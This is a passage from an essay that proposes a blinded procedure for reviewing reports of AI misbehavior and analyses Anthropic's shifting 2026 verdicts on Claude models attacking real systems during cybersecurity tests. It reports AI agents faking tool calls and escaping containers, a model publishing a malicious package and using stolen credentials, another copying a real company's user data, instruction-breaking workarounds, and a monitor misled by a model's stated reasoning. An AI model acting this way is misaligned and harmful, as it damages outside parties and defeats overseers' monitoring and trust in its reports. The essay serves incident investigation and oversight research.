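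Dror and Hampikian found a similar problem in DNA analysis in 2011. Two analysts who knew the background of a rape case had concluded that a suspect could have contributed to a mixed sample. The researchers gave the same data, without the background, to 17 other analysts. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and 4 found the evidence inconclusive.

Sequential unmasking, which Krane and colleagues proposed for DNA evidence in 2008, controls the order in which examiners receive information. An examiner first interprets the crime-scene sample and writes down which genetic profiles could have contributed to it, and only then sees the suspect's profile. In a later version, called linear sequential unmasking, examiners may revise their first finding within limits, but they must document the change.

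The two experiments show how strongly context can affect an expert's finding, but neither tested sequential unmasking, and five fingerprint experts are a very small sample. The method also requires someone who knows the whole case to decide what counts as context. An examiner may need to know what surface a fingerprint came from, for example, but not that the suspect has confessed. The person deciding can give away the answer by what they include or how they describe it.

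Sequential unmasking suits reviewers who must eventually learn the outcome, perhaps because they also have to recommend repairs. The order in which reviewers receive information matters more for humans than for a language model, because a person can't forget the outcome, while a model can at least consult a fresh copy of itself that never saw it. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants also gave an estimate before they learned the outcome, but their second answer was the one that counted. Sequential unmasking keeps the first finding on file, so if a reviewer changes a verdict from "reasonable" to "unreasonable" after learning of the damage, anyone can see when it changed and ask what new evidence justified it.

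## A blinded review procedure for AI misbehavior reports

A developer could review an AI agent's decision in a similar order, having reviewers commit to a verdict before they learn what the agent did and how the run ended. The six-step procedure below is a proposal. Other fields have used most of its parts, and researchers have tested some, but there seems to be no published test of the whole procedure on AI incidents.

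| Step | Who does it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the record and check it | Investigators | Digital forensics |
| 2. Choose the decision point | A case editor outside the panel | Filtering the case file for a forensic examiner |
| 3. Cut the record there | The case editor | The "reasonable officer" rule for police force |
| 4. Remove clues to the ending and mix in other cases | The case editor | Blind re-reading of scans |
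| 5. Estimate the risks and commit to a verdict | The reviewers, working alone | Written exercises on alternative outcomes |
| 6. Reveal the action, then the outcome | The case editor | Sequential unmasking |

### What existing frameworks cover

Published frameworks for AI incidents focus on what information to collect and which questions to answer. Ezell and colleagues sort possible causes into features of the system, circumstances of the task and errors by the agent. An underspecified request can fit two of these categories, because the circumstances include vague instructions and the errors include misinterpreting what the user intended. An investigator who chooses between the two is in effect judging whether the agent's interpretation was reasonable. The framework has no step for hiding the outcome from that investigator.

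Other frameworks add details that help estimate c, the burden of asking. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires each entry to give the agent's role, autonomy and tools, how the incident began, whether safeguards worked, and the source of the evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) separates the autonomy an agent's designers intended from the autonomy it had during the run. The latter affects c because an agent working alone overnight can't get a quick answer, whatever its designers intended.

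In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, proposed a framework for investigating misalignment incidents. OpenAI's models had just hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review deep investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would ask how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and what in its training produced the behavior. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The article doesn't mention blinding, which would be hardest in the cases that concern METR most, because the worst incidents tend to make the news.

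*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on working out why a model did something harmful, comes closer to blinded review. It suggests that investigators practice on models whose prompts and written reasoning they can't see, to test whether they can infer a cause from behavior. This would not hide how a run ended, and the essay suggests it for exercises rather than real incidents.

### Step 1: Preserve the record and check it

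Investigators first need to confirm that an AI agent did what the report alleges. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline claim that an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The next task is to secure the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes starting with the live state of the system and the text the model had in view, then moving to logs and searchable databases, and finally to the model's files and training history. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, or longer if an investigation begins, and recording the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. In the test-data example, the agent deleted the second table, so reviewers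 can judge how it looked beforehand only if the log or a snapshot shows its name, its rows and the date anyone last used it.

Privacy limits how much data a developer can keep. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even after an organization has disguised them. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores no logs by default, so a full review of their incidents may be impossible.

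Investigators can compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. Recomputing the hash later shows whether the file has changed, but not whether it was accurate to begin with.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports false entries in the Hugging Face records. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents taking a cybersecurity test. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task by the intended method. Some found a way to make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial of this technique, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

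About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. To estimate how much, METR picked 100 messages at random from a message board the agents had used and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Investigators of a deleted table could similarly compare the agent's record with the database's log.

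Developers can make such checks easier by recording an agent's actions independently. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system with three separate monitors that capture tool calls, commands and file changes. Software compares these with the agent's own account and scores how well they match. The monitors should run somewhere the agent can't reach, since the agents in the Hugging Face case broke out of their containers to fake their tool calls. If the record still has a gap near the decision point, the reviewers should know about it and qualify their verdict.

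### Step 2: Have an outsider choose the decision point

A case editor outside the panel decides which action the reviewers will judge. The editor usually has to know how the run ended, so they should not vote.

Where the record starts and ends can favor either side. In the test-data example, a record that ends twenty commands early might omit the evidence that nobody had touched the second table for a year, which makes the deletion look rash. A record that starts late might omit a morning message from the developer asking the agent to be careful with anything it didn't recognize. To decide where to stop, the editor should use the definition of a decision point and end the record just before the first action that fits only one reading, which here is the command that deletes the second table.

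Long runs can contain dozens of such actions. If the editor picks only the one that led to harm, the choice itself tells the panel where the trouble was. Four rules would help:

- Someone who doesn't know the ending marks every action that commits the agent to one reading. This is often practical, because many losses come to light only after the run is over.
- The editor checks that the harmful action is on the list, and notes it if it had to be added.
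- The panel judges the harmful action and at least two others from the same run. It takes them in order of time, because each later excerpt shows what the agent did earlier.
- The developer and the person who complained can both object to the stopping point before the panel meets. If they can't agree, separate reviewers judge each version, and the final report gives both results.

### Step 3: Cut the record and keep what the AI had been told

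Reviewers should receive everything from the start of the run up to the decision point, with no fixed limit on how far back they look, as the Supreme Court required in *Barnes v. Felix*. They should also see false statements exactly as the AI saw them. In four incidents Anthropic has described, the prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. A reviewer who reads a corrected prompt is judging a situation the model never faced. Reviewers also have to see any evidence in the run that contradicted the false statement, because a careful agent might have noticed it.

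An incident report written afterwards can't replace the original record. *Diviner* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of computer failures, observes that such reports often mix evidence available at the time with conclusions people reached later. It addresses this by reconstructing the information available when the incident happened.

Even with the right record, reviewers may have information that wasn't in the model's context. They may know the company's habits or recognize a table name from their own work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* separates what entered the model's context from what the agent could have looked up. The editor can give the panel both, on separate lists, and tell it to disregard facts on neither list. The second list should include only things that a quick, harmless check would have revealed, such as the table's owner.

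Reviewers may also have less information than the model had. Many of the transcripts METR studied ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), more than anyone could read in the time available. A panel will need a searchable copy of the transcript and someone who can answer technical questions. That person should answer only from what could have been known when the model made its decision, and send every answer to all the reviewers.

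Summaries are a risky substitute for full transcripts. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the transcripts, and found that these analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-looking description to a private Hugging Face project. The AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. Hiding the outcome would not correct this kind of bias.

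The editor should therefore hold back the model's written reasoning until the reviewers have given their verdict. The reasoning often reveals the model's next action, and reading it can make that action seem sensible. It may also be a poor guide to what the model believed. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. The reviewers can decide without the reasoning whether a careful agent could have acted on a particular interpretation of the request, but they will need it later if they want to know whether this agent was careful.

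### Step 4: Remove clues and mix in cases that ended well

Clues to the outcome can appear almost anywhere. The obvious ones are the complaint, the severity rating and the title of the incident report. Others include a folder named after the incident, a comment that an engineer added the next day, and documentation that describes a safeguard introduced since. When Brown and colleagues gave AI judges a false note about a run, it affected verdicts most when it appeared in the judge's instructions or in a final message. It still had roughly half that effect in the middle of the record, so the editor needs to clean the record as well as the covering instructions. Neutral notes can probably stay, because a note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

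AI reviewers with tools need a copy of the system as it was at the decision point. If they can open the live database, they will see that the second table is missing.

The editor can test the edited reports by asking a few people outside the panel to guess how each run ended and to point to the words that suggested it. If they point to the vague table name, the editor should leave it in, because the agent could see it and it is evidence about the risk. If they point to "urgent" in a file name, the editor has missed a clue. The editor should also list everything removed so that others can check whether the cuts were fair.

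If reviewers see only cases that began with a complaint, they can guess that each one ended badly, even when the editor has removed every trace of the outcome from the record. The editor should mix in similar decisions that ended well and tell the reviewers that the outcomes vary. These added cases need to involve about the same uncertainty as the disputed one, because a doubtful deletion would stand out among four obviously safe ones.

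If five reviewers each take two hours to read a case, adding four cases to the disputed one raises the total reading time from 10 hours to 50. If the editor draws the extra cases at random from similar requests, the verdicts also help show how often the agent is careless when nobody complains.

Famous cases can't be blinded, because most people who follow AI would recognize, for example, a record of agents breaking into Hugging Face, and a language model may have been trained on accounts of it. The editor can change names and places, but if the changes go much further, the panel will be judging a different case. Reviewers should state whether they recognize a case, so that the editor can separately report the verdicts of those who do. If they all recognize it, someone else can estimate p from how often similar decisions have gone wrong, and the reviewers can write out one or two other ways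 the run could have ended. These measures reduce the bias but are unlikely to remove it.

### Step 5: List the readings and commit to a verdict

Each reviewer works alone and begins by listing the ways a careful agent could have read the request. The list matters because innocent behavior can look sinister when nobody has considered the reading that explains it. Gerson and Aditya describe an experiment by Palisade Research in which AI models appeared to resist being shut down. The instructions did not make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the instructions explicitly put the shutdown first, the resistance vanished.

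The reviewer then gives each reading a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. In the test-data example, a reviewer might put 98% on the broad reading, that the developer wants both tables gone, and 2% on the narrow one. Next come the options open to the agent and what each would cost on average, including any that the reviewer would have preferred:

| Option | Time spent first (minutes) | Chance of a loss | Loss (minutes) | Average cost (minutes) |
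|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete both tables | 0 | 2% | 200 | 4 |
| Delete the first table and leave the second without comment | 0 | 98% | 10 | 9.8 |
| Ask about the second table | 5 | 0% | n/a | 5 |
| Copy the second table, then delete both | 1 | 2% | 10 | 1.2 |

The 10 minutes in the second row are for the developer to find the leftover table, work out what it is and delete it. On these figures, leaving the table wastes more of the developer's time than asking would, even though it may look like the cautious choice. As before, making a copy is better if the agent can, but deleting both without asking is reasonable if it can't.

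The reviewers don't yet know what the agent did, so they judge every option they have listed. This resembles the split trial that Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler proposed. It also protects an agent that annoyed the user by asking a sensible question.

Five reviewers are unlikely to all estimate 2%. Suppose copying was impossible, and they put the chance that the developer wanted the second table at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 10%. Asking is worthwhile if that chance is above 2.5%, so three would allow the deletion and two would not, although none of them knows about a loss. The final report should give this split, because the standard is whether a competent, careful agent *could* have acted on the reading. It is hard to deny that one could have if three of five careful reviewers would have done so.

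### Step 6: Reveal the action, then the outcome

The editor now tells the reviewers what the agent did. If the agent chose a reading that no reviewer had listed, they judge that reading before learning the outcome. It may be unreasonable, or the reviewers may have overlooked it, so each reviewer should explain which applies. The editor then reveals the agent's written reasoning, and finally the outcome. Reviewers may change their verdicts at each stage but must record each change and the reason for it.

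A later verdict should replace the blind one only if the reviewer can point to something missing from the blind record that the agent knew, or could easily have found out, when it acted. Suppose the panel learns that the developer spent 200 minutes rebuilding the second table. One reviewer changes from "reasonable" to "unreasonable" because the vague name should have been a warning. That name was already in the record, so the first verdict stands. Another reviewer makes the same change because investigators found an owner's name after the loss, which the agent could have seen by running one harmless command. The editor had left this off the list of things the agent could have checked, so the new verdict counts.

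*CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents as coworkers, shows why it is worth recording every stage of a review. Human reviewers checked an AI judge's pass-or-fail rulings three times: before seeing the ruling, after seeing it and after discussion. Both reviewers would have reversed 20 rulings at the blind stage, 6 after seeing the judge's decisions and 20 after discussion. They may have deferred to the judge when they first saw its rulings, or they may have noticed mistakes of their own and later changed their minds again. The middle figure alone would have made the judge look more reliable than the other two suggest. These reviewers were blind to a verdict rather than an outcome, but a log of changes would be useful for the same reason.

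A panel that judges each case alone can miss a pattern. Suppose an agent meets 20 requests in which deleting and asking are equally defensible, and it deletes in 18 of them. Each deletion may pass review, but an agent equally likely to delete or ask would delete at least 18 times in only about one of every 5,000 such sets, so this agent clearly prefers deleting. Someone should therefore compare the cases after the panel has judged them separately.

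*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a real case in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to save a small change to a software project, but a checking program blocked it because the project already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that broke its instructions instead of fixing all the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model used workarounds less often. They concluded that it was being lazy, but found no substantial evidence that it was knowingly acting against the developer's wishes. A single run could not have shown this, and an investigation's terms can also exclude the question of a wider pattern, as they did for METR in the Hugging Face case.

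The panel's verdict doesn't show whether the model meant harm. The essay calls a bad action misalignment if the AI knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if the AI didn't realize it was causing harm. An action based on an unreasonable reading could be either, and investigators may need replays to tell which it was.

### Measuring the bias with a second panel

A developer can test how much knowing the outcome changes its reviewers' verdicts by randomly assigning them to the blinded panel or a second panel. The second panel receives the same records and form, plus a statement of how each run ended. If it calls more of the harmful decisions unreasonable, the difference is an estimate of the effect.

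The number of reviewers needed depends on the size of the difference. Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment is a useful guide: 24% of students faulted the city's choice in foresight and about 57% in hindsight. Let a and b be these two shares. For each panel to have enough reviewers,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With a = 0.24 and b = 0.57,

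n ≈ 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.1089 ≈ 30.8,

so each panel needs about 31 reviewers. A more conservative formula for small groups gives about 40. Smaller differences take far more people. To detect a rise from 24% to 40%, each panel would need about 130.

Few developers could find 62 people to review one incident. They could instead give each new case to two reviewers and toss a coin to choose which one learns the outcome. After 31 harmful cases, they would have 31 verdicts from reviewers who knew the outcome and 31 from reviewers who didn't. This measures the average bias across cases rather than the bias in any one of them, and the same few reviewers will supply many of the verdicts, so the formula is only a rough guide.

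A developer using an AI reviewer can run 31 fresh sessions with the ending and 31 without it in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to that model and that case. To avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of their false note, Brown and colleagues had each judge assess every run three times with the note and three times without it, then compared the majority verdicts. A developer testing AI reviewers on many cases could do the same.

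Comparing the two panels' estimates of the probability p helps separate hindsight bias from outcome bias, though some reviewers may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match it. If the record is incomplete, part of the difference between the panels may also be legitimate.

The second panel also shows whether blinding is worth the effort. A developer that finds a difference of 30 points has good reason to keep paying for case editors and extra cases. If a test with hundreds of verdicts finds almost no difference, the developer could let reviewers see the ending and use the time saved to review more cases.

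## The changing verdict on Claude's 2026 cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Anthropic gave two different verdicts within six weeks on the same break-ins by its Claude models. Its investigators knew about the damage both times, so knowing the outcome can't by itself explain why the verdict changed. That knowledge could still have made either verdict harsher than the evidence justified.

### What the models did

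The break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), an outside company called Irregular ran the test environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

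The prompt did not specify which systems the model could attack. It could be read as permitting attacks only on the machines built for the exercise, or on anything the model could reach. Without internet access, both readings would have permitted the same actions, because everything the model could reach would have been part of the exercise. But the model had internet access, so the broader reading also permitted attacks on other people's computers.

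| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and copied its users' data | It lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
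| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organization's system after its own target shut down | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside party's machine after trying and failing to abort the task | It used up its token budget |

### Three accounts in six weeks

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By the next day it had found the first three incidents in the table among 141,006 runs. In its July 30 account, Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up, which had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test).

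The July account also criticized two of the models. Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognizing that the company was real, and Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The account gave the internal research model credit for stopping. Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two faults in the models, in addition to the operational failure. One was motivated reasoning, meaning that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to solve a narrow task. Anthropic presented these findings as preliminary and still thought that the false statement about internet access had contributed. It had not yet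 determined whether the models knowingly disregarded the signs.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what Claude had believed. It now thought Claude had favored the simulation explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and it called this reasoning "biased" instead of "motivated". It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide its actions.

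In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the July search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the Opus 4.6 incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Outside readers interpreted the September account differently. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* describes it as contradicting the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still reports that the model believed what it had been told, a claim Anthropic had just withdrawn.

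### How the replays worked

Much of the new evidence came from replays. The investigators cut a transcript at a chosen action, sometimes edited the text, and ran the model many times from that point. When a replay continued for several turns, another Claude model made up the tool outputs. A language model then graded whether the model had repeated the action. The investigators also paused transcripts to insert a question, such as whether the systems were real.

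An unedited replay estimates how likely the model was to act as it did. If the model takes the same action in 9 out of 10 replays, for example, the action was typical of it in that situation. An edited replay can show what the action depended on. Neither measures p, the chance that the model's reading was wrong, so a replay can show that the model tends to be reckless but not whether a careful agent could have acted on the same reading.

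Anthropic lists several weaknesses of the replays. The edits and made-up outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. The transcript still contains whatever the model did before the cut, so a model may continue an attack partly because it appears to have started one. Answers to inserted questions also changed with the wording. Anthropic says researchers have more experience interpreting written reasoning and follow-up answers, so it still trusts those more than replays.

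### Why 79% against 1% is not a fair comparison

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated the outputs as signs of a real system in only three cases, or 1% of its actions. It described them as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question in the other 27%.

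Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence but that its context biased it toward believing it was in a simulation. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish from these figures because part of the missing context was Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who had read that statement and had no reason to doubt it should have been slower to conclude that a system was real.

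Suppose a careful agent has read the statement and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is reaching real systems. It then sees an output that is three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulation. Its odds rise from 1:99 to 3:99, a probability of about 3%. A copy that has not read the statement and starts at 50% would move to 75% on the same output. The copy would label the output "real" and the agent would label it "simulated", although neither has made a mistake.

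But a careful agent can't do this indefinitely. After five such outputs, its odds would be 243:99, a probability of 71%. That figure may be too high, because it treats each output as independent evidence, and a good replica of the internet would make many outputs look real at once. Anthropic pointed out in July that such exercises commonly include realistic details. But Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and treated even the outside systems that installed its package as scripted actors in the exercise.

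Another difference is that the copies answered a direct question, while the original model commented on the evidence only if it happened to. This is not the main reason for the gap, because the original reasoning usually described the systems as simulated rather than leaving out whether they were real. Excluding the 27% that didn't address this raises the share of "real" labels only from about 1% to 1.5%.

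A bigger problem is that the 79% covers outputs from the whole run, and Mythos 5 had not yet seen most of them when it committed to publishing the package at about action 67. A judgment of that commitment without hindsight can use only the first 66 or so outputs, and Anthropic does not give a separate figure for those.

### Asking the model at the decision point

The inserted questions make a better comparison because the model answering them had the original context, including the false statement. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to the plan. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

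So the false statement did not stop Mythos 5 from seeing the danger early on, at least when asked. In its original reasoning, soon after committing to the plan, the model also wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

A model can truthfully say that an action *might* affect real systems even if it puts the chance at only 2%. At one point, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the investigators asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%.

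Even 1% may be too high a risk for what Mythos 5 was about to do. Under the adapted Hand formula, with c now standing for the burden of stopping rather than of asking, a p of 1% justifies acting only if L is less than 100 times c. Stopping would have spoiled one evaluation run out of more than 141,000. Malicious software on a public registry could harm anyone who installed it, and those people had no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 could therefore have acted unreasonably even if it had good reason to think it was probably in a simulation.

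A tester might object that a model that gives up at every 1% doubt would be useless in a realistic exercise. That is a fair point, and c should include the value of tests that a cautious model would abandon. But Mythos 5 could have taken a less drastic precaution than giving up. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real, whereas the internal research model did so at length.

### What changed the model's words and what changed its actions

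If Mythos 5 had acted mainly because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have made it more cautious. Anthropic tested this by adding details to the transcript, such as certificate information that looked genuine. At the point of commitment, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these details, compared with about 11% without them. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way.

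When the investigators added a plainer line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. This is evidence against the most alarming interpretation, that the model was willing to attack systems it knew to be real. It seems to have been willing to continue when it seriously doubted whether they were real and to stop only when it was sure they were, which fits Anthropic's charge of recklessness.

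The investigators also inserted a message limiting the exercise to the systems named in the task. Where it appeared affected how well it worked:

| Turns between the reminder and the replayed action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction. This qualifies its July conclusion that Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had set out the scope. The reminders in the replays came after the model had begun to stray, when it may be harder to stop, so a rule at the start could still have prevented the incident. But these results give little reason to rely on a single instruction at the start of a run that lasts many hours.

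In August, Anthropic advised its testing partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A claim describes what is possible, so if it turns out to be false, the model has to guess what is permitted. An instruction would have ruled out the broad reading even with the connection open.

### Hints of doubt the model did not express

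Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 doubted it was in a simulation more than it admitted. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When investigators asked why it was continuing after it had conceded some chance of harm, it went back to expressing certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%.

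Another method translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In 234 actions, the model's text described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the method translated the internal activity as a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the translations can contain invented details. These results give reason to doubt that the model believed what it wrote, but they don't establish that it was lying.

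### The model that stopped

The July account credited the internal research model with recognizing a real company and ending its attack. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of runs. An organization that judged the model by the original run alone would have mistaken a rare result for its usual behavior. Outcome bias can also favor lucky decisions, as it did for the surgeons whose patients survived.

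The model still deserves some credit. When the investigators replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, it never backed down, so its stopping depended on evidence that the target was real. It might also have stopped later. If every further stretch of 10 actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 49%.

However, if the model failed to stop for some lasting reason, more actions would not have helped, and it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

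The false belief that led to the attack was more typical. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a complete replica. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Separate copies judged 66% of its evidence to be signs of the real internet, while the model had judged 31% that way in its original reasoning. That gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, and the false statement could account for more of it.

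Part of the problem was that the model had no good way to give up. When investigators added an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it abandoned the exercise every time within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had an abort command and tried it eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command from working. A reviewer can't blame the model for failing to use a precaution that was unavailable, although it could still have stopped attacking.

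### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. When asked during the attack, Opus 4.7 said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that the model had authorization.

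Anthropic therefore tested evidence about permission separately from evidence about reality:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A message from the user prohibiting access | 0% |

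The model responded to signs that it lacked permission, so its behavior looks more like a mistaken reading of the request than indifference to the rules. The mistake may still have been careless. Only 1.5% of replays showed the model questioning who owned the site or whether it had permission, and a careful agent that had found a real company should at least have considered these questions.

When the investigators asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, Opus 4.7 always conceded that it had no permission. Anthropic describes this as the model acknowledging that it had overstepped. But in the same question, the investigators also asked what it should do if it couldn't point to a specific grant. That strongly suggests the answer, so the concession is not a good measure of what the model had understood beforehand.

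A reviewer should also judge the decision to visit the site separately from the model's later actions. Opening a page on a site with the expected name might have been reasonable. Later in the same run, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account, and by then it had described the users as real.

### What other models did at the same points

The standard of a competent, careful agent invites an obvious comparison. Anthropic replayed one turn from just before the harmful actions in three incidents, using other Claude models as well as the original one. The figures, which are approximate, show how often each held back:

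| Moment replayed | Model from the incident | Other Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 23% | Mostly between 53% and 100% |
| Internal model turns to neighboring systems | Near 0% | From near 0% to 85% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | Mostly between 20% and 49%, with one at 82% |

This is a better test of reasonableness than the gap between 79% and 1%. The other models had the same transcript up to the same point, including the false statement, and the harm had not yet happened. Most of them usually held back where Mythos 5 usually went ahead, which is good evidence that its choice was unreasonable. The other two cases are less clear. Five of the eight other models usually went ahead where the internal research model did, though only Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 did so about as often. Most also usually continued where Opus 4.7 did.

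The comparison is limited because a model may abandon a plan more readily when another model began it, and because all of these models come from one developer and may share faults. If most of them would have carried on at the real company's site, that could mean the interpretation was understandable or that Claude models are generally too careless about permission.

### A monitor that believed the reasoning

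Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One system reads transcripts afterward, looking mainly for sabotage but also for unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the investigators removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

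The July account also made the mistake of assuming that Claude believed what it said it believed. But removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor caught the internal research model only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the model's tool calls or outputs. The blinded procedure avoids both problems because reviewers read the reasoning only after giving their first verdict.

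### New evidence or hindsight?

The September verdict rests on much evidence that Anthropic lacked when it wrote its July account. At that point, it had known about the incidents for less than a week and had not run the replays. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of another capture-the-flag exercise, some affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so a connection left open by mistake can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior.

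The severity of the harm doesn't explain the new ranking of the models either. In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 incident as having the most serious impact, and Opus 4.7 was the only model it described as continuing after learning that its target was probably real. In September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5 and rated Opus 4.7 much less harshly. Reviewers who judged the models only by the harm they caused would have rated Opus 4.7 more harshly than Mythos 5.

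But some of the September case rests on facts already published in July. The July account quoted the "NOT okay" passage and reported that Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation and never revisited it. Anthropic later gave these facts more weight. The replays may justify that, but they also supplied a clear causal story, and Roese and Vohs found that a better story makes an outcome seem more inevitable. Six weeks of further incidents and public debate could also have encouraged a harsher verdict for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

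Anthropic does not mention blinding the people who reached the verdict. It calls its ratings of each transcript subjective and says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. In its study of training, it defined the severity of biased reasoning by the outcomes, so the same faulty argument would count as milder if it led to less harm. That definition would not work for judging whether the reasoning was sound, though it may be a sensible way to set priorities.

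Anthropic also selected the cases by harm. It searched for break-ins and reports only that it found no others of similar or worse severity. It does not say how many runs had the same false statement and open connection but ended harmlessly. Those runs could include models that reached the internet and stopped at once, which would show how a more careful agent read the same situation, as well as models that were as reckless as Mythos 5 but happened to damage nothing.

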